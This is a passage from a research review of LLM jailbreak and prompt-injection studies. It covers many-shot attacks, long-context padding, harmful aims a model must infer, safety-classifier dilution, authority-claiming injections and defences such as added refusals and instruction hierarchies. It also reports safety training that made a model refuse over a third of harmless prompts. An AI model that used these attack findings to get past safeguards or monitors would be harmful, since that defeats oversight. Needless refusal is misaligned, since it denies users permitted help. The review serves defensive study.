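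Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The researchers replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in RLHF with many-shot attacks of up to 10 examples, so that the reward model penalised the model whenever an attack worked. This improved the starting level but not the exponent. In Anthropic's summary of the research, Anil and colleagues say fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". The evidence is again the NLL of replies with a specific wording, which is a weaker guide to how often the model would have complied.

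SFT flattened the curve for harmless examples, but not the one the researchers were targeting. After SFT, adding more harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned from training what harmless answers look like, so the examples gave it no new information.

### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

Adding warnings to the prompt worked better. Anil and colleagues put a paragraph before the attack to warn Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick, and a one-sentence reminder after it. With 205 examples in the attack, the success rate fell from 61% to 2%, and it stayed low at every length they tested. Putting 20 refusals of other harmful questions at the start of the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%.

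The refusals may have done so little because, in the odds formula that Zhang and colleagues use, harmful examples add to the log odds of a harmful reply and safe ones subtract from them. A fixed number of safe examples therefore subtracts a fixed amount, just as a lower prior would. If each refusal cancels one harmful example, the attacker needs 20 more harmful examples to offset 20 refusals, which is a small number in a prompt of 205. A developer could add more refusals as attacks get longer, but Anil and colleagues consider that impractical.

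It is less clear whether the warnings slow the learning or only outweigh its effect. The researchers report success rates for this test but not NLLs, and the likelihood of a harmful response can rise while the success rate stays near zero. They also did not measure whether the warnings made Claude 2.0 less useful.

Adding safe examples can also reduce a model's general performance. When Zhang and colleagues added eight harmless examples to every prompt, average scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7 to 3.1 points in three Qwen3-VL models. They therefore propose a separate detector that rates each prompt's risk. Low-risk prompts pass through unchanged, the riskiest get a refusal, and only those in between receive the extra examples.

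### Flattening the curve in Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery combined two defences for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They filtered the special role markers out of the user's text, which forces the attacker to use imitations, and they fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some of these examples were attacks, each containing 8 to 65 harmful answers or insults and ending in an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used varied imitations. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational and in-context learning abilities.

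The table shows how often the model gave an inappropriate reply to the longest attacks, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These attacks had 48 examples, except in the third test, where they had 28. The fine-tuning data came from the same sources as the first and last tests, but not the second and third.

| Test | No defence | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
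| Harmful questions, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Fine-tuning also changed the slope, which Anil and colleagues could not do. In the insults test, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional examples no longer made an insult more likely. On the second and third sets of harmful questions, the slope became slightly positive. On the first set, the curve still fell, but about half as fast as with the filter alone.

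Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation markers in their training data and say the defence does not generalise beyond its training set without them. Prompt length may also explain the different results. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and tested on prompts with 30. Ackerman and Panickssery never tested a prompt with more examples than their longest training prompts, so their flat curves may not stay flat at 500 examples.

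For the first set of harmful questions, they project that jailbreaks will reappear at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, if the slope stays constant. They treat this as out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of 128,000 tokens. The defence may therefore only increase the number of examples an attack needs on that set.

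The filter's success may also depend on the model being small. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resists some filtered attacks only because it can't understand the imitation markers. A more capable model could work out what they mean from the context, as Claude 2.0 did with unrelated words.

Meta may already have given this model some training against the attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models, describes SFT on safe replies that follow unsafe examples. It credits this training with "effectively neutralizing" attacks of up to 256 examples and reports little or no increase in needless refusals. But the safety results focus on the 405B model, and the 8B model still insulted users in 96% of the attacks above. Either the smaller model benefited less or the training didn't carry over to these attacks.

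### One refusal at the end

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no training. It adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a short refusal, after the user's question. They view the attack as temporary fine-tuning and reason that if harmful examples shift the model's activations, a refusal should shift them back.

They argue that one refusal could offset dozens of harmful examples because safety training has already gathered the activations for many different harmful requests into one compact region linked to refusal. An example that points towards that region should therefore have an unusually strong effect, but they don't measure whether it does.

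The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. According to the paper's main results, the attacks used 32 harmful examples.

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals added | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

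The attack success rate stayed at about 4% or lower in all four models tested with up to 256 examples. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks fell only slightly, from 33.9 to 33.6, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. MUSE, a defence that trains the model on multi-turn attacks, left Llama with an attack success rate of 25.0% and raised its refusals of those harmless requests to 28.0%.

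The refusal's effect depended almost entirely on its position. In Llama, the same refusal lowered the success rate only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and 42.5% in the middle. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their design, but it fits poorly with their theory, which adds up the shifts from all the examples regardless of position. A simpler explanation is that the model gives most weight to the most recent text, as Dai and Patel found when they moved harmful examples closer to the request. Anil and colleagues' warnings may have worked partly for the same reason, since one of them came after the question.

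If so, the model still learns from the harmful examples, and the defence overrides that learning at the end of the prompt. That may be enough in practice, because the developer always controls that part of the prompt. But Chen and colleagues did not test the defence against attackers who know about the added refusal and write their prompts to counter it.

### More reasoning before the answer

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason more before answering. Neither model had been trained against many-shot attacks. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had filled with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem.

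Longer attacks succeeded more often at a given amount of reasoning, but the success rate for an attack of a given length fell towards zero as the amount of reasoning grew. More reasoning therefore raises the number of examples an attacker needs, but it also uses more of the developer's computing time.

The results on harmful requests were less encouraging. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. When the researchers reworded the requests in the past tense, the success rate rose to as much as 25%, and extra reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because it is often unclear whether answering the reworded request breaks any rule. They also found a way to make the models reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

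### Does a fix have to harm in-context learning?

Training a model to resist many-shot jailbreaks may also weaken its ordinary in-context learning. Both become more effective along the same kind of curve as examples are added to the prompt. If they rely on the same parts of the network, training that weakens one should weaken the other. Anil and colleagues conclude only that protecting a model without this side effect "may prove challenging", and they leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could do it.

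Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether their fine-tuned model could still learn a task from examples in its prompt. They gave it up to 64 examples that matched strings of ones and zeros with strings of the words "even" and "odd", without instructions. It did almost exactly as well as the original model. Training had flattened the harmful curves, fully or in part, without visible loss on this task.

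The test is easy to pass because the fine-tuning data included number puzzles for this purpose. Even so, the result casts doubt on the claim that a shared mechanism makes a trade-off unavoidable. Even if a model uses the same attention heads for both kinds of learning, training may still be able to stop it from following a particular kind of example. Cruder methods did produce the predicted trade-off. When the researchers added vectors to the model's activations to help it tell users' text from its own, the change was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary in-context learning.

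The proof by Wolf and colleagues does not settle the question either, because it assumes that more text keeps adding evidence. A curve that stayed flat at every length would violate that assumption, but nobody has shown one that stays flat beyond a few dozen examples.

The drawbacks that Ackerman and Panickssery found were mostly in style. In long, friendly conversations, two AI judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on a general chat test did not change significantly.

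Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested the uses that these defenses are most likely to impair. A moderation team might fill a prompt with illicit advertisements to teach a model to label new ones, and a novelist might supply dozens of cruel lines of dialogue to show the model how a villain talks. In both cases the examples look much like an attack, but the user needs the model to learn from them.

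## Do models refuse less when the prompt is long?

Longer prompts make some chat models refuse less often and others more often. Many-shot jailbreaks cannot isolate the effect of length, because each added example also demonstrates compliance. A cleaner test puts one request in a single long prompt, without examples of bad behaviour, and varies the text around it.

### Risky requests with long documents

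In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired 1,543 risky requests with web documents that covered the same topics and averaged 5,424 words. They gave 16 chat models each request with and without its document. Every model gave fewer safe answers with the document. The share of safe answers fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.0% to 76.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The scoring exaggerates these falls. With a document, each model answered twice, once with the request before the document and once after it, and both answers had to be safe. Without a document, it answered once. A model that answers safely 74.2% of the time would give two safe answers only 55% of the time if the answers were independent, so the scoring could explain about 19 of the 61 points that Llama lost. It could explain all of Mixtral 8x7B's fall from 44.7% to 20.1%.

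The researchers then tested the effect of content separately from that of length in two Llama 3.1 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They replaced some documents with random words or with documents on other topics, keeping the length the same. All four models were least safe with the relevant document, and the two kinds of irrelevant text had similar effects. A relevant document may supply material for a harmful answer or make the request look like ordinary summarizing.

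One experiment tested the effect of length by starting with the 500 most relevant words of each document and gradually adding the rest. The Llama models became steadily less safe as more text was added. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed. It therefore seems that length matters for the Llama models, while relevance matters more for the GPT-4o models.

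Kim and colleagues found that filling a Llama model's prompt with ordinary prose or meaningless placeholder text often weakened refusals at least as much as filling it with harmful examples. Most of their tests also used a jailbreak instruction. The topic of the harmful examples made little difference. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, also found that harmless surrounding text can weaken refusals.

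### Agents with padded contexts

Agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts with simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions, which came with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would reflect the added text rather than the difficulty of the task. The table shows the results as they added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task description.

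| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |
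| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell. With 200,000 tokens of padding, the rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but about 40%, half the original rate, according to the main text. Grok scored zero on harmless tasks at that length, so refusing less did not make it more capable of helping with harmful ones.

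On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was coherent prose, worse when it was random tokens, and worst when it described other tasks. The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok fell more slowly when the padding came before the task description instead of after it. The researchers suggest this is because that order keeps the instructions closer to the steps the agent has to carry out.

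### A refusal can be a sign of confusion

A refusal rate counts every response that a judge labels as a refusal, whatever the cause. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose as its performance on harmless tasks halved. The model may have lost track of the task and replied that it could not help. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these refusals.

GPT-4.1-nano's refusals did, however, rise earlier for tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities than for other harmful tasks, which could mean that safety training played a part. But performance on fraud tasks also tended to fall faster, perhaps because they require more steps, so confusion could explain the pattern too. The model refused less with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, even though its performance continued to fall, so confusion does not always produce a refusal.

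*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how confusion can resemble a refusal. A prompt stated that one variable was 100, a second was equal to the first, and a third was 46 more than the second. After 25,000 blank spaces, it asked for the third. The model correctly worked out that the second variable was 100, then wrote that it did not know that value and could not answer without more information. The paper also reports that commercial models occasionally refused to recite harmless text from a long input.

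Dilution cannot fully explain this kind of failure. In another experiment, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The relevant text kept all the attention it would have had in a short prompt, and only its distance from the question changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 66.5% on mathematics problems and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming problems. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 mostly held up better in a similar test that used blank spaces as filler. These tests show that length can reduce a model's accuracy, but none of them involved harmful requests, so they don't show that length changes refusals.

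For agents, when they refuse matters as well as how often, because an agent that refuses late may already have searched for information or sent a message. Hadeliya and colleagues found that some agents refused only after they had started using tools, and that longer padding made these late refusals a larger share of all refusals, especially for Grok. The researchers accessed the models through outside services, so they could not rule out that a provider's safety filters caused some of the refusals.

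### How safety classifiers miss unsafe text

Tests of safety classifiers, which label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, most clearly separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Developers often run one of these classifiers alongside a chat model as an extra check. Many are fine-tuned chat models, and their training uses mostly short texts. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 classifiers in *LongGuard*, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately.

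Researchers placed one unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and measured classifiers' recall, the share of unsafe inputs they flagged. As the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average recall fell by 50 points. Accuracy on safe inputs fell by only about 1 point, so the main problem was unsafe inputs being labelled as safe.

Adding filler makes the input longer and the unsafe passage a smaller part of it. To separate these effects, the researchers built a second set of inputs by repeating the unsafe passage to fill the same length.

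| Rest of the input | Recall at 250 words | Recall at 32,000 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| More copies of the unsafe passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

Repeated inputs contain only unsafe text at every length, so dilution cannot explain the 18-point drop. If length causes the same 18-point drop when the rest of the input is harmless filler, dilution accounts for the other 33 points. This split is uncertain because repetition gives the classifier more chances to detect the passage. It also puts copies at the start and end, where the classifiers generally detected unsafe text better than in the middle. The effect of length alone could therefore be larger than 18 points.

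Recall fell from 86.4% to 0.1% for WildGuard but only from 83.7% to 68.9% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. Some of WildGuard's drop occurred because it produced no valid label for about 40% of the longest inputs, which the researchers counted as errors.

The researchers also measured attention in six classifiers as each one chose its label. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. If attention were spread evenly, the share for a passage of fixed length would fall by a factor of 128, so the unsafe text still received more than an even share. But a lower share was associated with a weaker preference for the "unsafe" label, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

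Two interventions support the idea that dilution lowers recall. When the researchers hid the filler in inputs of 8,000 words or more, recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left the filler visible and multiplied attention to the unsafe passage by eight in the heads that best picked it out, recall rose by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention to the passage in these heads therefore affects recall, but increasing it recovered only a small part of the loss.

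A simple remedy is to split the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flag the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. With settings chosen for each classifier and length, this raised the six classifiers' average detection of many-shot attacks from 74% to 100%. However, in the main test, the share of safe inputs they wrongly flagged rose from 17% to 29%. Before splitting, one classifier caught only 11% of the many-shot attacks, mostly because the examples in the prompt disrupted the format of its output. In-context learning can therefore interfere with the classifier as well as the model under attack.

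These results don't transfer directly to refusals. A classifier that overlooks an unsafe passage lets it through, but a chat model that overlooks a harmful request cannot carry it out. Dilution would make a chat model more dangerous only if the model still noticed the request but overlooked the reasons to refuse it. Related text also affected the two kinds of model differently. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage slightly improved the classifiers' recall, whereas the chat models that Lu and colleagues tested were least safe with relevant documents. Those documents could help a chat model answer the request, which a classifier doesn't do.

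### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

A chat model can fail to refuse a harmful request when no single passage states it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful requests, each in two versions. One version stated the request outright in the context. The other implied it through several incomplete statements, which the model had to combine to work out the aim. Both versions ended with the same neutral question.

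The researchers tested 15 models with no filler and with book text filling the context to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. The table shows the share of responses they counted as safe. The figures for inferred aims are averages over three ways of dividing the information.

| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
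| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Having to infer the aim lowered the average by 45 points before the researchers added any filler. Extending the context to 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 13, and nearly all of that loss had already appeared at 16,000. For most models, the need to infer the aim mattered more than length. GPT-OSS-120B was an exception, losing little when it had to infer the aim but a lot as the context grew. Qwen3-Next became safer with longer contexts.

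Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful aim, so a muddled or incomplete answer counted as safe. Confusion in long contexts would therefore make a model look safer than it was, so it cannot explain why most models' safety scores fell.

A test with harmless requests supports this. The researchers split these in the same way, and GPT-OSS-20B worked out what they were at least 95% of the time at every length. The model could usually combine the pieces, but it often did not refuse when the aim was harmful. At 64,000 tokens, only 40% to 53% of its responses to harmful requests were safe.

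At 64,000 tokens, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its share of safe responses from 12% to 63%. The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggests why. At low effort, the model usually combined the pieces without recognising that the aim was harmful, but it made this mistake much less often at high effort. Longer reasoning may not always help, since *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that an internal signal of refusal in Qwen3-14B weakened as its reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

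### The cost of extra safety training

Fu and colleagues also tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that had received extra safety training. They measured over-refusal with harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark.

| Model | Safe when the aim is stated | Safe when the aim is inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
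| With SafePath training | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 training | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

SafePath and STAR-1 both made the model safer, but they also made it refuse more than a third of the harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse rather than from better recognition of harmful aims. SafePath narrowed the gap between requests that state a harmful aim and requests where the model has to infer it, from 38 points to 18. STAR-1 widened the gap to 45 points because it helped more when the aim was stated. The published figures for these models do not separate short contexts from long ones, so we can't tell from them whether extra safety training reduces the effect of length.

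### Few of these tests include a base model

When a post-trained model refuses less on long prompts, post-training is not necessarily the cause. The model might handle long contexts badly because its post-training examples were short, or it might already have had this weakness after pretraining, where distant tokens were also rare. Lu, Hadeliya, Du and their colleagues tested only chat models, so their results cannot distinguish these explanations. The original model in the safety-training comparison was not a base model either, because it had already learned to reason from another model's outputs.

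Of these studies, only the one by Kim and colleagues compared how a true base model and its chat version responded to harmful requests in long prompts. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable when the prompt contained harmful examples than when it contained harmless ones. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to the harmful examples but more vulnerable to the harmless ones. This hints that post-training can create a new weakness, perhaps because any series of helpful answers makes a chat model more likely to keep answering.

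This comparison of a base model with its chat version is weak evidence because it covers only one pair of models and 50 requests. The researchers also kept only requests that chat models had refused without any examples, which could make the chat version look safer than the base version before examples are added. A low jailbreak success rate also means something different for the base model, which may fail to give a harmful answer because it continues the harmless pattern in its context, not because it refuses.

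A fairer comparison would give the base and post-trained models harmless plain-text tasks with the same padding. If the base model's performance fell just as quickly, post-training would be an unlikely cause of the confusion that Hadeliya and colleagues observed in agents. Changes in refusal would still need a separate test, because a base model hasn't been trained to refuse.

Chen, Wu and Hu compared six fine-tuned classifiers with their original models, most of which were already chat models. Largely the same attention heads picked out the unsafe passage before and after fine-tuning. In 32,000-word inputs, the strongest of these heads gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention in the classifiers as in the original models. Fine-tuning on mostly short texts therefore strengthened attention to unsafe material in long inputs, but not enough to prevent the loss of recall.

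## Are instructions hidden in long documents more likely to be followed?

Adding harmless text to a document has little effect on how likely an undefended chat model is to follow an instruction hidden in it. In a benchmark that pairs short and long versions of the same items, average attack success changed by at most about five points. However, some defences that stop nearly every attack on short inputs fail on long ones.

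### Learning to follow instructions, and learning whose

In a typical instruction-tuning example, the instruction comes from the user, so the model can learn to follow instructions without learning to check who wrote them. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) conjectured that this is why prompt injection works, because tuned models are so good at recognising instructions that they also follow those they find in data.

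Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) provide some early evidence in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*. They compared the base model LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models that other developers had made from it by instruction tuning. They gave each model single sentences of about ten words, with and without a short request in front to translate or paraphrase the sentence, and measured how much the request changed the model's attention between the words of the sentence. They compared this change with the difference between two nearly identical versions of Vicuna.

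The request changed attention by more than the yardstick in all three models, especially in the early layers. The effect shrank in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. Putting five random words in front of the sentence did not have this effect. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the base model's existing response in the layers closest to the output. But the study measured attention rather than obedience, and it used openly stated requests in very short texts, so it does not show whether models follow hidden instructions or how distance matters.

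A more direct test keeps the tuning but shows the model the source of each token. *ASIDE* (2025) does this by giving instruction tokens and data tokens different internal representations during ordinary instruction tuning, with no safety examples. Average injection success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. This fits the idea that ordinary tuning teaches models to follow instructions without teaching them which sources to follow. Labelling the tokens is not enough to stop injections, though, since 28.1% still succeeded on the second test.

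### Four jobs with long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The models had to review a research paper, screen a CV, summarize an email thread or review a code change. The attacker wanted the paper to score 8 or 9 out of 9, the CV to be judged "qualified", the email summary to include a link, or the code change to be approved. Each task had 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones.

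The table shows how often the attacker got the desired result on the synthetic documents. The plain attack just states what the attacker wants, and the other claims to come from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no attack | Llama 3.1 8B, plain | Llama 3.1 8B, authority | GPT-4.1, no attack | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
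| Paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 59% | 79% |
| CV screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 18% | 98% |
| Email summary | 0% | 21% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Code review | 13% | 34% | 87% | 27% | 30% | 86% |

The plain instruction barely affected GPT-4.1 in two of the four tasks. For example, the model approved 27% of code changes without an attack and 30% with one. The authority attack succeeded at least 68% of the time in every combination of model and task. It also worked on newer models. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 8% and 10% without an attack. On real documents, it succeeded every time with papers, emails and code, but only 42% of the time with CVs.

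Some of this may happen because the model believes false claims, rather than because it follows instructions. In the paper-review task, the authority text also makes false claims about the paper's quality and awards. A model that believed them would give the paper a higher score even if it ignored the command, and chat models often accept false claims that are sufficiently detailed.

### What happens when only the length changes

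Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the paper, testing the same attack on the abstract alone, the abstract with two other sections, and the full text. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on the abstract and 93% with two sections added, so greater length could hardly have raised the success rate.

Meta SecAlign 8B was much worse at resisting injections in long inputs. Its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 3.1 8B to resist injections and gave untrusted text a separate role in the template. On three older benchmarks with short inputs, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. In the length test, they succeeded 0% of the time on the abstract and 2% with two more sections. The researchers list 78% for the full paper, but every number in that row matches an average over all four tasks. Their separate results for each task show success rates of 100% for paper review,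 100% for CVs, 71% for code and 40% for emails. They did not test the stronger 70B version.

The researchers offer two possible reasons, dilution of the defence's signal and a change in the relative positions of the trusted and hidden instructions, but tested neither. A third possibility is that defence training teaches shortcuts that work only on inputs like the training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found such a shortcut in two older defences, StruQ and SecAlign. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 4% of the second. The trained model had apparently learned to reject text late in the prompt, whoever wrote it, because attacks in the training data often appear there. Nobody has checked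 whether Meta SecAlign learned something similar.

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) isolates length better. It starts with short passages, each with a question and an injection, and uses GPT-5.4-mini to add text on the same topic before and after the sentence with the answer. This produces 694 matched pairs of short and long passages, and the long ones average 4,032 words. The paper tests three chat models with five kinds of injection. The table gives average attack success with no defence and with a "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's question after the document.

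| Model | No defence, short | No defence, long | Sandwich, short | Sandwich, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2% | 87.4% | 61.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 75.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.5% | 73.5% | 32.6% | 27.7% |

As the passages grew, the average success rate fell slightly in one model, rose slightly in another and stayed level in the third. If dilution weakened the hidden instruction, the rate should have fallen. Results also varied by attack. In Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate rose from 43% to 58% for an attack that uses special characters to break up the formatting, but barely changed for the plain attack.

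Other defences lost most of their effect in the long versions. With a reminder before the document not to follow instructions in it, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 43.1% of the time on the short passages and 81.4% on the long ones. With a general warning about malicious content, the rate rose from 51.1% to 80.4%. Both long-passage rates are slightly higher than the 75.5% with no defence. Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution of the warnings, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the injections, which are also short, remained effective.

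The researchers' own defence, MINE, needs no training. It splits the document into short spans and keeps those most closely related to the question and to one another, which usually removes an off-topic command. The average attack success rate stayed below 2% in all three models at both lengths. It rose to 4.8% on short passages and 23.2% on long ones when an attacker who knew the method planted two on-topic instructions at opposite ends of the document. Under the same attack, the sandwich defence's failure rate rose from 16.3% to 39.8%, so long documents can give a capable attacker an advantage. MINE also suits questions with short answers better than tasks like peer review, where the model needs the whole text and the attacker's command is about the document itself.

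### Does a later instruction win?

The three studies that bear on recency each vary something different. In *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues moved the injection within the document:

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Only code review shows a large effect. With 100 documents per task, the margin of error is up to about 10 points, so the difference for emails could be due to chance. Instructions in the middle were also as effective as those at the end, whereas a steady preference for recent text would make the end more effective. This differs from Dai and Patel's result with harmful examples, where the middle was about as weak as the front. A command on the first line of a code file may simply be easier to ignore than one further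 down.

In the paired benchmark, the position of the defence seems to matter more than that of the attack. The reminder came before the document, so it was further from the answer when the document was long, and there it stopped working. The repeated question came after the document and worked at least as well on long passages as on short ones, except against the attacker who planted two instructions. Similarly, a single refusal at the end of a many-shot jailbreak worked better than one at the start. The reminder and the repeated question also differ in content, so position may not fully explain the difference between them.

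Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether an injection's success depends on when an agent encounters it. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, alternated between reasoning and using tools. Rashidi put an injection in the result of its first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, testing each position in 20 scenarios. The overall success rate fell steeply at later positions, mostly because the agent had often finished before it reached the injection. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, excludes those runs.

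| Tool call with the injection | Success in all runs | Runs that reached it | Success in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Second | 20% | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 10% | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth | 0% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

All 20 tasks needed at most three tool calls, so the zeros at the bottom are weak evidence about agents with longer jobs. Rashidi's suggestion that cleaning only the first tool result would stop 67% of successful injections also holds only for tasks this short.

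Deeper injections have more ordinary material between them and the user's request, but each is still the newest text in the context when the agent reads it, so this experiment doesn't really vary recency. If distance weakened the request's influence, later injections should have succeeded more often once the agent had read them. There is no sign of that, but the numbers are tiny and the runs that got further involved different tasks. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection at any depth, partly because it often answered without using a tool.

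### The missing comparison with base models

The long-document benchmarks and the agent study all used chat models. Gao and colleagues included a base model but tested it on ten-word sentences. No published study appears to compare a base model with its chat version on hidden instructions at equal length. The conjecture that post-training creates the weakness is reasonable, but nobody has measured whether post-training changes how far away a hidden instruction can be and still work.

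In such a test, a base model's trouble with the requested format could look like resistance, as it did with misleading cues. To avoid this, the test could use plain text for both models, end the prompt just before the score, and measure how much the hidden instruction raises the probability of a 9 at each length.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers now train models to treat some sources as more authoritative than others. In the version that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use at OpenAI, system messages come first, then messages from the developer of the app, then the user's, and then the results of tools, which include web pages and files. The procedure for settling conflicts goes down the ranks:

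1. Start with every possible response.
2. Take the highest-ranked instruction and keep only the responses that satisfy it.
3. Do the same for each lower rank, but skip any instruction that would leave no responses.

Suppose the system message requires a particular data format, the user asks the model to include the word "kiwi", and a web page contains an instruction to write plain prose. The model should use the required format, include "kiwi" and ignore the web page's instruction.

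The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks of this kind. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote the conflicting messages and revised them after seeing which ones worked. A short program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, which made the grading harder to game. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, since a model can otherwise score well by refusing everything.

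After training, attack success fell from 56% to 0% on OpenAI's internal injection test, but only from 12% to 9% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. Paid human attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% against the trained one with a monitor checking its answers. Training also slightly reduced chat quality, lowering the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%.

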